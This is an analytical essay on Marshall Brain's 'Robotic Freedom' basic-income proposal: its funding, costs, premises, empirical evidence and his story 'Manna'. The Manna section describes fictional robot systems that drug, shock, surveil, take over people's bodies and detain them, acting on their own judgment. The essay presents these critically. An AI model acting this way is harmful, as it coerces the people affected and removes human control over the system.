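# Marshall Brain's "Robotic Freedom" and his case for a guaranteed income in an automated economy

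## The $25,000 stipend and how it would be funded

In *Robotic Freedom*, an essay he put on his website in 2003, the American engineer and writer Marshall Brain said he expected robots to take about half of the jobs in the United States within a few decades. In response, he proposed paying every citizen a stipend of $25,000 a year. Such a payment is usually called a basic income, which is regular cash paid to every person regardless of what they earn or own and whether they work. Brain used that term in the title of a later essay, *Basic Income* (2014).

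Brain was best known for HowStuffWorks, a website of plain-language explanations. He started it as a hobby in 1998, and Discovery Communications acquired it in 2007. He had degrees in electrical engineering and computer science and taught at North Carolina State University from 1986 to 1992, according to the NC State College of Engineering's *Remembering Marshall Brain* (2024). He returned in 2012 to direct a program for student entrepreneurs. He died in November 2024.

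"Robotic Freedom" is the third part of a series. In the first part, *Robotic Nation*, Brain started from an ordering kiosk at a McDonald's and predicted that robots would very likely hold more than half of US jobs by 2050 or so. Slashdot, a news site popular with programmers, linked to it on July 24, 2003. Brain (2003) reported on his blog that about 16,000 people visited that day and that Slashdot readers left more than 1,000 comments. The second part, *Robots in 2015*, is mostly about why robot makers would not hire the people robots displace. The third part cites the August 18, 2003 issue of Time, and the sociologist James Hughes was discussing the essay by September 22, so it came out in August or September. Brain kept adding to the text afterwards, and the passages on email postage and on a fine against Microsoft date from 2004.

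Hughes (2003), in *Getting Paid in Our Jobless Future*, traced some earlier versions of the idea. In March 1964, 34 left-wing intellectuals, including the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, wrote to President Lyndon Johnson about what they called the Triple Revolution, in weapons, human rights and automation. They argued that "the traditional link between jobs and incomes is being broken" and asked for an adequate income for every individual and family as a matter of right. The sociologist Daniel Bell replied in 1965 that automation was affecting only a couple of industries. Hughes conceded that the signers had misjudged the timing. He also cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had suggested taxing robot industries to pay for pensions and gradually lowering the retirement age to birth.

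### What each citizen would receive

Brain states the plan most clearly in a one-page summary on his website. He describes a central account that would collect money from many sources and pay it out every month in equal shares to all American citizens. The initial target is $25,000 per person per year "in today's dollars", and the amount would rise from there. Nobody would have to look for work or prove need. Since everyone would receive a check, Brain wanted to dismantle Social Security, the federal pension system, and redirect its taxes into the central account, along with all the money then spent on poverty.

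Whether "every citizen" includes children greatly affects both what a family would receive and what the plan would cost. Hughes reported a payment to every American adult, but Brain divides the money among "every man, woman and child" in *Robotic Nation FAQ*, an accompanying list of questions and answers. A couple with two children would then receive $100,000 a year, in a country where the median household income in 2003 was about $43,000. If only adults counted, the same family would get $50,000, and the total cost would fall by more than a quarter. Brain never mentions a lower rate for children, and the rest of this section follows his figures and counts everyone.

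### Where the money would come from

Brain lists sixteen possible sources of revenue for the central account. He says he does not agree with all of them and offers them to start a discussion, so it would be unfair to read the list as a budget. Still, it is the only detailed account he gave in 2003 of who would pay.

In several of Brain's examples, citizens would earn money from public property. He begins by proposing to sell advertising space on the backs of banknotes, then extends the idea to highway bridges, roadsides, the asphalt itself and, "to be extreme about it", the Washington Monument. The government would also fund the account by selling oil, timber, water and other natural resources, auctioning radio spectrum, and selling naming rights to states and the nation. Companies such as Disney would pay for exclusive licenses to characters whose copyright had expired.

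The account would also receive corporate fines, punitive damages from lawsuits, tolls from express lanes, the proceeds of a national lottery, and a charge of about a cent on every email.

Brain also suggests a heavy tax on income above $500,000 or $1 million, similar treatment for very large inheritances, and a tax on the "extreme profit" of companies that face little competition. He adds taxes on luxuries, alcohol and tobacco, a value added tax, and national property and sales taxes. He justifies the tax on high incomes by arguing that an executive's $20 million comes from customers who paid too much. But the money could instead have come out of the shareholders' profits, in which case the tax would need a different defense.

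Brain's list of taxes includes a "robotic income tax", even though he dismisses the idea of taxing robotic labor earlier in the essay. He argues there that the country has never taxed other forms of automation, such as burglar alarms that replace security guards, and that the revenue would pass through the government into something like the existing welfare system. The central account addresses the second objection, but the first still applies, and Brain does not return to it or explain which machines would count as robots.

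The last source is a national mutual fund, which would hold shares in every US corporation on behalf of all citizens. Existing companies would give the fund a percentage of their shares, 20 percent in Brain's example, and new companies would give the same percentage when they formed. Alternatively, a company that kept profits instead of distributing them would give the fund a matching amount of stock. The fund's dividends would go into the central account. Citizens would then own part of the economy, whereas a tax only gives them a claim on its income, and this difference became more important in Brain's later writing.

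### The Alaskan model

Brain cites the Alaska Permanent Fund as evidence that such a system can work, describing it as a central account "already in operation". Alaskans created the fund in 1976 by voting 75,588 to 38,518 to amend the state constitution. The amendment, as quoted in the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *A Legacy of Stewardship for Generations*, requires the state to put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties and similar revenue into the fund. The state invests this money and may spend only the earnings, not the principal. Since 1982, it has used part of the earnings to pay residents a yearly dividend (Fortune, 2025).

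Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend was about $1,500 in 2002, the figure Brain uses. In 2026 it was $1,200, including a $200 energy relief payment, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). After inflation, that is less than half of the 2002 payment. Sabbatini, of the Juneau Independent, notes that the $1,000 dividend in 2025 was the lowest in the program's history, adjusted for inflation.

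The fund has not shrunk. It stood at $91.9 billion in its 2026 annual report and had sent $3.8 billion to the state government (Alaska News, *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state*, 2026). Most of that money pays for public services. The 2025 dividend was expected to cost $685.3 million (Juneau Empire, *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*, 2025), less than a fifth of a transfer of that size.

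This history bears on one of Brain's main claims for the central account, that its payments would not be "subject to the whims of politics". The Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024) explains that Alaska's legislature has set the dividend in budget negotiations since 2017. Fortune reports that the old formula would have given residents about $3,800 each in 2025, and the Juneau Empire adds that since 2020 lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years. Alaska shows that a government can send everyone an equal check for more than forty years, but also that legislators will cut the check when they need the money for something else.

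Alaska is also a poor guide to the size of Brain's payment. The state limits its yearly withdrawal to 5 percent of the fund's market value, according to a Business Wire press release (2026). At that rate, paying $25,000 a year would require $500,000 in assets per person, or $150 trillion for 300 million people. Even with its oil, Alaska has about $124,000 for each of its roughly 740,000 residents.

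### The arithmetic

Paying $25,000 to 300 million people would cost $7.5 trillion a year. Brain's FAQ gives the country's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces in a year, as $10 trillion, which would make the stipend 75 percent of GDP. The official figure for 2003 is closer to $11.5 trillion, which would make it about 65 percent. "Robotic Nation" gives the wages of all 114 million company employees in 2000 as almost $4 trillion, about half the cost of the stipend.

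The table compares the amounts Brain mentions with that target. It divides each amount by 300 million people and separates annual from one-time funding. The mutual fund entry is an estimate. According to the national accounts, US corporations paid roughly $400 billion in dividends in 2003, so a fund with a fifth of all shares would have received about $80 billion.

| Source | Total | Per person | How often |
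|---|---|---|---|
| All advertising on public property | $100 billion | $333 | Yearly |
| Email postage at one cent | $100 billion | $333 | Yearly |
| 20% of corporate dividends | about $80 billion | about $270 | Yearly |
| Microsoft's entire 2003 profit | $10 billion | $33 | Yearly |
| Tobacco settlement | $300 billion | $1,000 | Once, in installments over decades |
| Spectrum auction on the British scale | $35 billion | $117 | Once per license term |
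| Fines on investment banks | $1.5 billion | $5 | Once |
| Microsoft fine of 2004 | $613 million | $2 | Once |
| **The stipend** | **$7.5 trillion** | **$25,000** | **Yearly** |

Advertising and email postage together would bring each person about $670 a year. With the mutual fund and all of Microsoft's profit added, the total is still under $1,000, or about 4 percent of the $25,000 target. Even if the mutual fund owned every share of every company, 2003 dividends would have paid each person only about $1,300.

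Brain writes that the Microsoft fine would work out to about $200 per person, which is a hundred times the correct figure. The European Commission imposed the fine, so the money would not have gone to the US Treasury anyway.

Brain's postage estimate assumes 10 trillion emails a year, but the charge was meant to deter spam, and he wrote on his blog that spam in his business inbox outnumbered real mail by hundreds to one. If the charge worked, most of the emails it was supposed to tax would no longer be sent. Several other sources on the list, such as cigarette taxes, oil royalties and existing fines, were already funding other things in 2003, so moving them to the central account would leave other budgets short.

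That leaves the big taxes, as Brain seems to have known. In his one-page summary, he says the money would come primarily from the productivity of robots and from what he calls the concentration of wealth, the growing share of income and assets held by the richest households. He gives no rates or revenue estimates for any of these taxes. US households had a total money income of roughly $6.6 trillion in 2003, and Brain notes that the richest fifth received about half of it. Even a tax that took every dollar from that fifth, without changing how much they earned, would raise only about $3.3 trillion, less than half the cost of the stipend.

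### Starting with $500

Brain replied to the objection that the country could not afford the stipend. He wrote in the FAQ that the payment would grow to $25,000 over one to two decades. In 2004 the central account would collect $150 billion, about what he thought the Iraq war and reconstruction might cost in 2003, and send everyone $500. In 2005 it would collect $300 billion and send everyone $1,000. People would spend the money, the economy would grow, and "soon" GDP would be $20 trillion instead of $10 trillion. The argument depends on a multiplier, the total change in output caused by one extra dollar of spending, which Brain took to be well above one.

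The first two steps are modest, and the federal government could easily have funded $150 billion. The difficulty is how fast the check would have to grow. If it rose by $500 every year, as it does from 2004 to 2005, it would take fifty years to reach $25,000. To get there in twenty, it would have to rise by almost $1,300 a year. The government would then need to find nearly $390 billion in new permanent revenue every year, on top of what it had added in earlier years. On a ten-year schedule, it would need more than $800 billion in new revenue each year.

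Growth would help, but less than Brain suggests. US GDP did pass $20 trillion in 2018 without any stipend, but part of the increase was inflation, and Brain had set his target in 2003 dollars. By 2018 the equivalent payment was about $34,000 and there were about 327 million people to pay, so the full stipend would have cost about $11 trillion, still more than half of GDP. If output had instead doubled after inflation with no increase in population, the stipend would take 37.5 percent of GDP. Taxes at all levels of government came to only about a quarter of GDP in 2003, and that money was already going to schools, roads, the military and medical care.

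In the FAQ, Brain argues that a payment of $25,000 is "very easy to imagine" because the federal government already spends more than $2 trillion a year, or about $20,000 per household. But the $25,000 would go to each person, and his own figure for federal spending per person is $7,000.

### Gross and net cost

The $7.5 trillion is a gross cost, meaning everything the central account pays out. Supporters of a basic income usually reply that the net cost matters more, which subtracts the taxes recipients pay back and the benefits the payment replaces. In a country of two people, one with no income and one who earns $100,000, paying each of them $25,000 has a gross cost of $50,000. If the earner pays a new $50,000 tax to fund it, half of that tax returns the earner's own stipend, so the net cost is the $25,000 that goes to the other person.

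The distinction is real and makes Brain's plan look less impossible, but how much less depends on details he left open. Social Security paid about $470 billion in benefits in 2003. Federal and state programs for the poor cost somewhat more if medical care is included, though a cash payment would not obviously replace that care. Ending Social Security and all of these programs would save about $1 trillion and leave $6.5 trillion to raise.

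Personal income in 2003 was a little over $9 trillion. Covering the remainder with a flat tax on all of that income would take a rate of about 70 percent, on top of the taxes people already paid. A single person with an income below roughly $36,000 would come out ahead, and one with a higher income would lose. For a family of four the dividing line would be about $143,000, so many families would gain. The tax and the stipend would cancel out for people near the line, but they would still lose 70 cents to the new tax on each additional dollar they earned. Taxing the stipend too would lower the rate, but only by making the stipend smaller.

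Brain was not firmly attached to the $25,000 figure. He wrote of "$25,000 or $30,000 per year", to increase with the productivity of robots, in *Relax, Wage Slaves* (Brain, 2003), a commentary from October of that year. Consumer prices have risen by about four fifths since 2003, so $25,000 then is about $45,000 in 2026, or $180,000 a year for a family of four. The gross cost for some 340 million people would be a little over $15 trillion a year, which is just under half of current GDP and about twice federal spending. The cost as a share of GDP has fallen since 2003 because the economy has grown faster than prices and population combined.

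## Why Brain thought everyone should be paid, and the objections

Brain's argument for the stipend has five premises, spread across the essay and the FAQ. He expected robots to displace about half of all workers, and he expected the gains to go to owners and executives. He thought businesses would then run short of customers unless people got money from somewhere other than a job. He also thought the stipend would free people to create things and turn down bad work, and that the other proposed policies would fail.

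### 1. Robots will displace workers faster than new jobs appear

Brain says at least half of American workers are in what he calls people-powered industries, such as fast food, retail, delivery, construction and hotels, and he treats all of those jobs as replaceable. In the FAQ, he expects about 50 million people to be out of work. Even if new jobs eventually appeared for them, he thinks each person would first go through a year or more of turmoil.

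Readers objected that machines have always destroyed some jobs and created others. Brain answers that robots differ from earlier automation in four ways:

1. No single technology has ever threatened half of the labor force. Broom makers and human calculators were small groups.
2. Earlier industries hired many of the people they displaced, but robots will build and repair other robots.
3. The machines of the industrial revolution were tools that needed human operators. Intelligent robots would compete with people for every job, and they would keep getting better and cheaper.
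4. Productivity gains used to bring workers higher wages and shorter hours. Now most of the money goes to the wealthy.

The first reason does not account for farming, which employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and about 2 percent in 2000, although that change took a century and Brain expected his within about twenty years. The second is weak because most displaced farmhands found jobs in unrelated industries, not with tractor makers. The third matters most, because inventing new jobs does not help if a robot can learn any new job more cheaply than a person can. The fourth is about who gets the money, which is Brain's next premise.

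Brain expected the change to be sudden because it had been sudden in chess. Computers lost to strong players for decades, then beat nearly everyone once they had enough processing power. He predicted the same for the job market between 2030 and 2040, when desktop computers would match the human brain. The economist Robin Hanson (2015) disputed this kind of reasoning in *How To Survive a Robot Uprising*. He was reviewing *Rise of the Robots* by Martin Ford, a software engineer who also proposed a basic income. Hanson pointed out that computer prices had fallen dramatically for 70 years while machines had displaced workers at a fairly steady rate. He inferred that jobs vary greatly in how much computing power it takes to automate them, so there was no reason to expect a large group of jobs to disappear at once. That inference is less secure now that a single AI model can write software, answer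 customers and draft contracts, because one advance can affect many occupations together.

The essay and the FAQ give different dates. In the essay, Brain predicted that robots would be helping customers and stocking shelves by 2015 and that stores would be fully automated around 2020, with the big chains laying off some 10 million people at about the same time. None of this happened. American retailers employ roughly 15 million people, about as many as in 2003, and they cut only 6,000 jobs in November 2026, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. Brain also took the "jobless recovery" after the 2001 recession as an early sign of automation, but employment passed its previous peak in 2005. The FAQ's window of 2030 to 2040 has not begun, so the essay's missed dates do not refute it, but they are a reason to trust his timing less.

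As of late 2026, there is no mass unemployment. The US unemployment rate was 4 percent in November, although employers cut a net 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The rate excludes people who have stopped looking for work, and Rainey notes that the labor force shrank by 1 million over the year.

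Some evidence suggests that AI has affected young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no economy-wide displacement in payroll records for millions of Americans through June 2026. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs, mostly because employers were hiring fewer of them. The authors do not claim that AI caused the whole gap, which narrows when they account for education. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in graduate unemployment in summer 2026, even when counting graduates who wanted a job but were not searching. Both findings could be true if graduates who miss out on exposed jobs are finding other ones.

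Danish data show a similar slowdown in hiring. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) compared firms that started using AI in 2023 with other firms. They found that by late 2025, employment at the firms using AI was 11 percent lower, relative to its earlier path, than at the others. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time workers, which employ too few people to affect the national total.

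### 2. The gains will go to owners and executives

Brain asks what would happen if Wal-Mart, which then had 1.3 million employees, replaced a million of them with robots. He answers that the savings could only go to executives and shareholders.

The savings could also go to customers. If Target and Kmart bought the same robots as Wal-Mart, competition would push all three chains to cut prices. Brain replies in the FAQ that current trends send much of the savings to shareholders, and that cheaper bread is no use to someone with no money. The second point is sound, but his own example counts against the first. He reports that Wal-Mart made $8 billion on revenue of $246 billion, a margin of about 3 percent, after decades of rising productivity. Microsoft, which he says had no real competition, kept 31 percent. Who gains from robots therefore depends a lot on how much the companies that make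 and use them compete.

Brain's main evidence is the distribution of income. The richest fifth of households received about 40 percent of US income in 1960 and about 50 percent in 2000, and he expected robots to speed up the trend, raising the top fifth's share to 60 percent and then toward 70. The Census Bureau's latest figure is 52.4 percent for 2025, as Contreras (2026) reports in *Household income hits record, but lower earners lose ground*. Brain was right about the direction, but the trend slowed. The top fifth's share rose about ten points in the forty years before 2000 and less than three in the twenty-five years after. At the pace since 2000, the share would take more than sixty years to reach 60 percent.

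The Census figures are also poor evidence about owners. They leave out capital gains, which go mostly to the rich, as well as taxes, tax credits and aid such as food stamps, according to Conversable Economist's *US income inequality before taxes and many transfers census data* (2025). The same article attributes the rise mainly to high salaries, and partly to education. Households headed by a college graduate had about twice the income of those headed by someone with only a high school diploma in 2004, and 2.3 times as much in 2024. Many of those who gained were well-paid employees, and Brain expected robots to threaten engineers and programmers too.

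The labor share, the part of business income that goes to workers, is a better test. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that it fell from 66.2 percent in late 1960 to 53.7 percent in early 2026. It then fell to a record low of 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). Executives' salaries count as labor income, so this measure misses some of the concentration Brain described. Most of the fall came before 2010, too early for AI to explain it. Even the recent productivity gains predate AI, according to the economist Gregory Daco in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026). Older kinds of automation may have contributed to the fall, along with trade and weaker unions.

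### 3. Without wages, people cannot buy what robots make

Brain describes the economy as a loop in which companies get all their money from people's spending, and all of it eventually returns to people as wages, dividends or benefits. He argues that if robots replace the workers, companies lose their customers.

But the money that no longer goes to workers goes to owners, who can spend or invest it. Ford answered that one very rich person will not buy thousands of cars. Hanson replied that wage inequality had risen worldwide for centuries without an economic collapse, and noted that Ford himself had conceded that new industries might serve a very wealthy elite. In that case, total spending could hold up while most people had little to spend. Their poverty would be a strong reason to pay them, but businesses would still have customers without the payments.

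Brain also believed the stipend would make the economy grow, through the multiplier. When someone spends an extra dollar in a shop, it becomes income for the owner and staff, who spend part of it elsewhere, and so on. But a stipend paid for by taxes also takes money from people who would have spent some of it, so it raises total spending only if the recipients spend a larger share of each extra dollar than the taxpayers would have. Suppose the government takes $100 from someone who would have spent 40 cents of each extra dollar and gives it to someone who spends 80 cents. The first person spends $40 less and the second spends $80 more, so total spending rises by $40 in the first round. If everyone after that spends 60 cents of each extra dollar, the next rounds add $24, then $14.40, and so on, and the total increase approaches $100.

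Brain calls the stipend a simple extension of a tax rebate, but the government borrowed to pay for the rebates he had in mind, so it did not have to take the money from other consumers at the time. In *Household Expenditure and the Income Tax Rebates of 2001*, Johnson, Parker and Souleles (2006) used the random order in which the government mailed the checks to estimate that households spent about two thirds of the money within six months, and that poorer households spent a larger share. People spent less of the first pandemic payments in 2020. In a survey by Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber (2020), *How Did U.S. Consumers Use Their Stimulus Payments?*, households reported spending about 40 percent and using the rest to save or pay off debt. People would probably spend more of a permanent income than of a single check, but permanent taxes would also make the people who paid them cut their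 spending more than temporary ones would.

None of this supports the claim in the FAQ that GDP would soon double. With the figures above, doubling GDP would mean moving a sum as large as the economy's entire output from people who save more to people who spend more. Extra spending also raises output only while there are idle workers and machines. US unemployment was about 6 percent in 2003, so output could have risen by a few percent, and further spending would have raised prices instead. Robots could produce much more, but then they would be the cause of the growth, and the stipend would help people buy what they made.

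Brain answers the worry about inflation by pointing out that existing federal spending, including Social Security payments to tens of millions of people, has not made prices rise much. This is a reasonable answer for a payment funded by taxes, since taxpayers have less to spend, but that also means the payment boosts the economy much less than he claims. A payment funded by borrowing is more likely to raise inflation. Jordà and colleagues (2022), in *Why Is U.S. Inflation Higher than in Other Countries?*, estimated that pandemic support may have added about 3 percentage points to US inflation by the end of 2021. That support included other programs besides checks, and it came when factories and ports were struggling to deliver goods.

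Brain also claimed that a guaranteed income would guarantee spending and largely end recessions. But his central account pays out whatever it collects. Profits and very high incomes fall sharply in a recession, so the taxes on them would fall too, and the monthly checks would shrink when people most needed them. The account would need a reserve or permission to borrow, and Brain provides for neither.

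### 4. Security frees people to create and to refuse bad jobs

Brain thinks a stipend would reveal "millions of Rowlings" who now scrub toilets or work two jobs. J. K. Rowling was a single mother on public assistance when she wrote the first Harry Potter book, and three publishers turned it down. His other example is Linux, a free operating system that he says thousands of programmers built by donating their time.

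These examples show that people will do valuable work without an employer, but not how many more would do so with a stipend. Rowling did get a small government income, which was enough for her to finish the book. Brain's complaint is that she found welfare humiliating, which supports paying everyone rather than only the poor. The stipend would not have changed the publishers' minds. Many programmers have worked on Linux as employees of companies such as Red Hat and IBM.

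Brain makes a stronger argument, about freedom, in the FAQ. He writes that when losing a job means becoming homeless, an employer can play desperate people off against one another and drive down wages. He calls this economic coercion. With $25,000 a year, workers could refuse unpleasant jobs, and employers would have to pay more for them, improve them or automate them. This argument applies to any badly paid job, whether or not a robot could do it.

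Many readers told Brain that the stipend would create "a nation of alcoholics". He answered with examples of people he knew: his wife, who had left a well-paid engineering job to raise their children, her parents, who lived on Social Security and a pension, and rich friends who volunteered and started businesses. None of them had become alcoholics. But his wife and her parents had stopped doing paid work, which is the more serious worry because the stipend depends on taxes. Brain replied that such people still help the economy by spending money. That does not explain who would produce what they buy until robots can do so.

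OpenResearch, a nonprofit research group, organized the largest US trial of this question. It gave 1,000 randomly chosen low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, ending in 2023, and gave a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) reported that the larger payment reduced the share of people in the labor force by 2 percentage points and working time by about 1.3 hours a week. Not counting the payments, recipients' income was about $1,500 a year lower than the comparison group's. Most of the freed time went to leisure. Recipients did not end up in better jobs, contrary to what Brain's argument about coercion would predict. However, three years of support may not be enough to make people risk leaving a job.

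A smaller German trial found no reduction in work. The charity Mein Grundeinkommen and the research institute DIW Berlin reported in 2025 on 122 people living alone who received 1,200 euros a month for three years. They worked about 40 hours a week on average, the same as the comparison group.

Alaska's dividend, like the stipend but unlike the payments in these trials, is permanent and goes to everyone. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a weighted combination of other states whose job markets had looked similar before the dividend began. The dividend had no detectable effect on the share of people with jobs, but it raised the share working part time by 1.8 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu suggest that some people worked less while the extra spending created jobs for others.

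These results don't show how people would respond to $25,000 a year. Someone who knows the money will stop in three years has good reason to keep a job, and an Alaskan cannot live on $1,500 a year. The recipients also didn't face the high new taxes that would pay for Brain's plan and further weaken the incentive to work. Lottery winnings are closer to a large, lasting income. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth and Unearned Income* (Golosov and colleagues, 2024) estimated that winners earned roughly 50 cents less for each extra dollar of unearned income. If that held for the stipend, an adult would earn about $12,500 less a year on average. This might not matter in a fully automated economy, but while the stipend was being phased in over one or two decades, it would shrink the income Brain planned to tax.

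### 5. The alternatives will not work

Brain considers several other responses to automation before proposing the stipend, and dismisses each in a few sentences. He argues that banning robots would cause economic stagnation and leave people scrubbing toilets for another thousand years. He thinks a higher minimum wage is a good idea but unlikely to happen, and it would not help workers who lose their jobs to robots. He likes the idea of a shorter work week, but low-paid people were working 60 hours in two or three jobs, and he expects companies to resist the change. He rejects a larger welfare system as politically unlikely and unpleasant to live on, and government make-work as meaningless.

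Brain's case against a ban is convincing, as is his point that no minimum wage helps someone without a job. But he dismisses several other proposals as politically unrealistic, a standard he doesn't apply to his own plan. A Congress unwilling to raise the minimum wage would hardly approve a stipend costing most of GDP. Congress did pass an increase in 2007, which raised the minimum wage from $5.15 to $7.25 an hour by 2009. In objecting to public jobs, he also assumes that they would be useless, though a government could pay people to care for the elderly or repair bridges.

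Brain leaves out some of the closest alternatives to his plan. A negative income tax, which the economist Milton Friedman proposed in 1962, tops up low incomes and reduces the payment as earnings rise. It could guarantee the same minimum income with much smaller payments to people who already have enough. Wage subsidies would help people whose jobs survived but paid less. Governments could also combine several of these policies, so the stipend may be unnecessary even if no single policy solves the whole problem.

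### Whether the robots are a distraction

In his review of Ford, which does not mention Brain, Hanson concluded that Ford's real concern was inequality and that "all that stuff about robots is a distraction". Anyone who dislikes inequality, he wrote, can support larger transfers whatever its cause, or set up a basic income that responds to it automatically. He suspected that Ford brought in the robots because most people were not very bothered by inequality and had to be frightened by something else.

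Hanson backed his doubts with a bet of $1,200, at 12 to 1 odds, that the labor share would not fall below 40 percent by 2025, and it never came close to falling that far. He also calculated that many AI fields would need another two to four centuries to reach human-level ability, because experienced researchers had told him that their fields had typically covered only 5 to 10 percent of the distance in twenty years. A commenter on *Ford's Rise of Robots*, Hanson's post about the review on his blog Overcoming Bias, objected that most informed people expected it to take two to four decades. Progress since then has been far closer to the commenter's view than to Hanson's.

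The criticism fits part of Brain's case. He complains about executive pay, the working poor and wasted talent, all of which existed in 2003, and he wanted the first checks to go out in 2004. Automation did not cause Rowling's poverty. Someone could agree with all of this and favor a basic income without expecting robots to take people's jobs.

Brain's case for a payment as large as $25,000, however, depends on robots producing enough to pay for it and continuing to do so when people stop working. Without the robots, his other arguments support a smaller payment that most people would have to combine with a job.

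## From a cash payment to a share of what robots produce

Brain offered two ways to share the gains from automation. Under the stipend, private owners keep the robots and every citizen gets the same amount of money. In his 2003 story *Manna*, people own the robots together and take equal shares of what the robots make.

Brain meant both proposals to prevent what happens to Jacob, the story's narrator. Jacob works in education until software takes over his job. Robots then put him on a bus to a welfare dormitory built of terrafoam, a cheap material made from foamed clay. The government in the story has stopped sending welfare checks because it is cheaper to house and feed people directly. Each windowless building was designed for 76,800 people, in 5-by-10-foot rooms. The food is acceptable, but robots turn back anyone who walks too far and drug those who keep going.

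A stipend would have kept Jacob out of the dormitories, since the robots take only people with no means of support. But rich people control the government, which already replaced welfare checks with dormitories and could cancel a stipend too. This gives people a reason to want a share of the robots themselves.

### How the Australia Project works

Two visitors, Linda and Cynthia, tell Jacob about the Australia Project. Its founder, Eric Renson, comes from the open-source software movement and wants material goods to be as free to everyone as open-source code. He proceeds in five steps:

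1. Renson forms a company, 4GC, and sells a billion shares at $1,000 each, which raises $1 trillion. Each person can use only one share.
2. The company buys 1.5 million square miles of the Australian outback for $250 billion, or about $260 an acre. The rest of Australia later joins.
3. It buys mines, factories and other companies, and builds automated factories to make robots. Making a billion people self-sufficient costs about $600 billion, apparently including the land.
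4. Robots turn the company's raw materials into goods, using mostly solar and wind power. They break down everything people discard and use it again.
5. Each member gets 1,000 credits a week to spend on anything in a catalog.

Brain calls the goods free because 4GC owns the land, the energy supply and the robots, so it has no one to pay. Producing them still uses resources, such as electricity, that others could have used, so the credits limit how much each person can use. A product's price in credits reflects the resources that go into it, with no profit added.

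Cynthia spends about 70 credits a week on clothes, enough for a new outfit every day. Housing costs 100 to 500 credits a week, so even the most expensive home would leave her 430 of her 1,000 credits for food, travel and everything else. Brain gives no food prices, but Jacob thinks food costs almost nothing, and many members never spend all their credits. Members can also pool credits for large projects. In one, millions of people pay in advance for trips to a hotel in orbit, and the robots then build space elevators to take them there.

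These prices would not work for everything. A beach house that takes the same materials as a desert house would cost the same, and far more people would want it than could have it. The robots would have to use a lottery, a waiting list or a higher price. Brain also sets aside a large block of resources for scientists and inventors, so members do not divide everything equally through credits. Someone has to decide the size of that block, much as Alaska's legislators decide how much of the oil money to spend on public services.

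### What $600 per person would have to buy

Divided among a billion people, $600 billion is $600 each. By Brain's figures for GDP and population, the US economy produced slightly more than that per person every week in 2003. The World Bank (2006), in *Where Is the Wealth of Nations?*, estimated that the United States had about $80,000 in buildings, machinery and other produced capital per person in 2000, while low-income countries had about $1,200. 4GC would therefore have about half as much capital per person as low-income countries, yet Brain has it provide a life of luxury. If 4GC invested the $600 and paid out 5 percent a year, the limit Alaska uses, each member would get $30 a year.

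Brain answers that robots can build more robots. Catching up with the United States, from $600 to $80,000 per person, would take about seven doublings. That would take seven years if the robots could double everything 4GC owned each year, or seventy if each doubling took a decade. Members would also have to live on very little at first, because robots can't build more robots while they are building houses. In the story, 400,000 new residents arrive every day, so the robots have to house 146 million more people each year.

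They would also have to handle every stage of production, including mining, chipmaking, power plants, medicine and their own repairs. If they could not make some essential part, 4GC would have to buy it from outside, and its $600 per person would not last long.

In *Imagining Elon Musk's Million-Person Mars Colony* (2017), Brain later estimated how much labor this involves. A million colonists would need about 810 million hours of work a year for food, housing, health care, manufacturing, research and other needs, even with a good deal of automation. At that rate, a billion people would need the work of about 440 million full-time employees. The robots in *Manna* do all of this work. In his Mars plan, most adults work up to 180 days a year in return for their share, because Brain accepted that robots could not yet replace them.

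### Whether the credits are a basic income

The credits resemble a basic income in that every member gets the same amount each week, and nobody has to work or prove need. But unlike cash, they buy only what 4GC's robots provide. They also go only to shareholders, and fewer than one in six of the world's about 6.3 billion people in 2003 could have joined.

Members must also sign nine principles, which commit them to equality, recycling, honesty, avoiding harm and obeying the rules. The principles also rule out anonymity and ownership, and encourage people to live as they choose and keep improving things. Because nobody owns anything, members keep their possessions only until they return them or die, and cannot leave a house to their children. Brain does not say whether people who leave the Project can take any wealth with them.

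The ban on anonymity goes furthest. A system logs where everyone walks and who looks up those records. An implant called Vertebrane in each member's neck carries all signals between the brain and the body. Brain describes robot referees that monitor what each person sees and hears and watch for broken rules. If someone runs at another person with a raised bat, a referee disconnects the attacker's brain from the muscles and takes control of the body. Referees then detain and retrain the attacker. They also detain people for screaming obscenities in public.

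Brain defends this system on the grounds that members make the rules themselves, there is very little crime, and, according to Linda, people always control their implants. She contrasts this with Manna, the American management software that gives the story its name and punishes slow workers with electric shocks. But people are not in control when a referee disconnects their muscles, and a majority could vote for oppressive rules. Anyone who resisted those rules would do so under constant surveillance.

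Jacob asks what would stop someone from taking over the implants and creating an army of zombies. Linda replies that the system learns and makes judgments instead of blindly running programs, and that its moral code is stricter than most people's. This is not very reassuring, because someone who controlled what the system learned might be able to change its judgments.

In the FAQ, Brain promised that the stipend would let people live "without being beholden to anyone". But 4GC has more power over its members than the employers he accused of economic coercion have over their workers, because it supplies each member's food, home and medical care. Someone living on a stipend can leave a bad landlord for another. The Australia Project would make people much richer than the stipend would, but less independent. Terrafoam also provides free food and housing under robot supervision, so members' safety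 depends heavily on keeping their vote and on the referees respecting it.

### Buying shares before the robots arrive

Jacob escapes from terrafoam because his father bought two shares in 4GC for him years earlier. Jacob gives the second share to his roommate, Burt. People whose families did not buy shares have no such way out.

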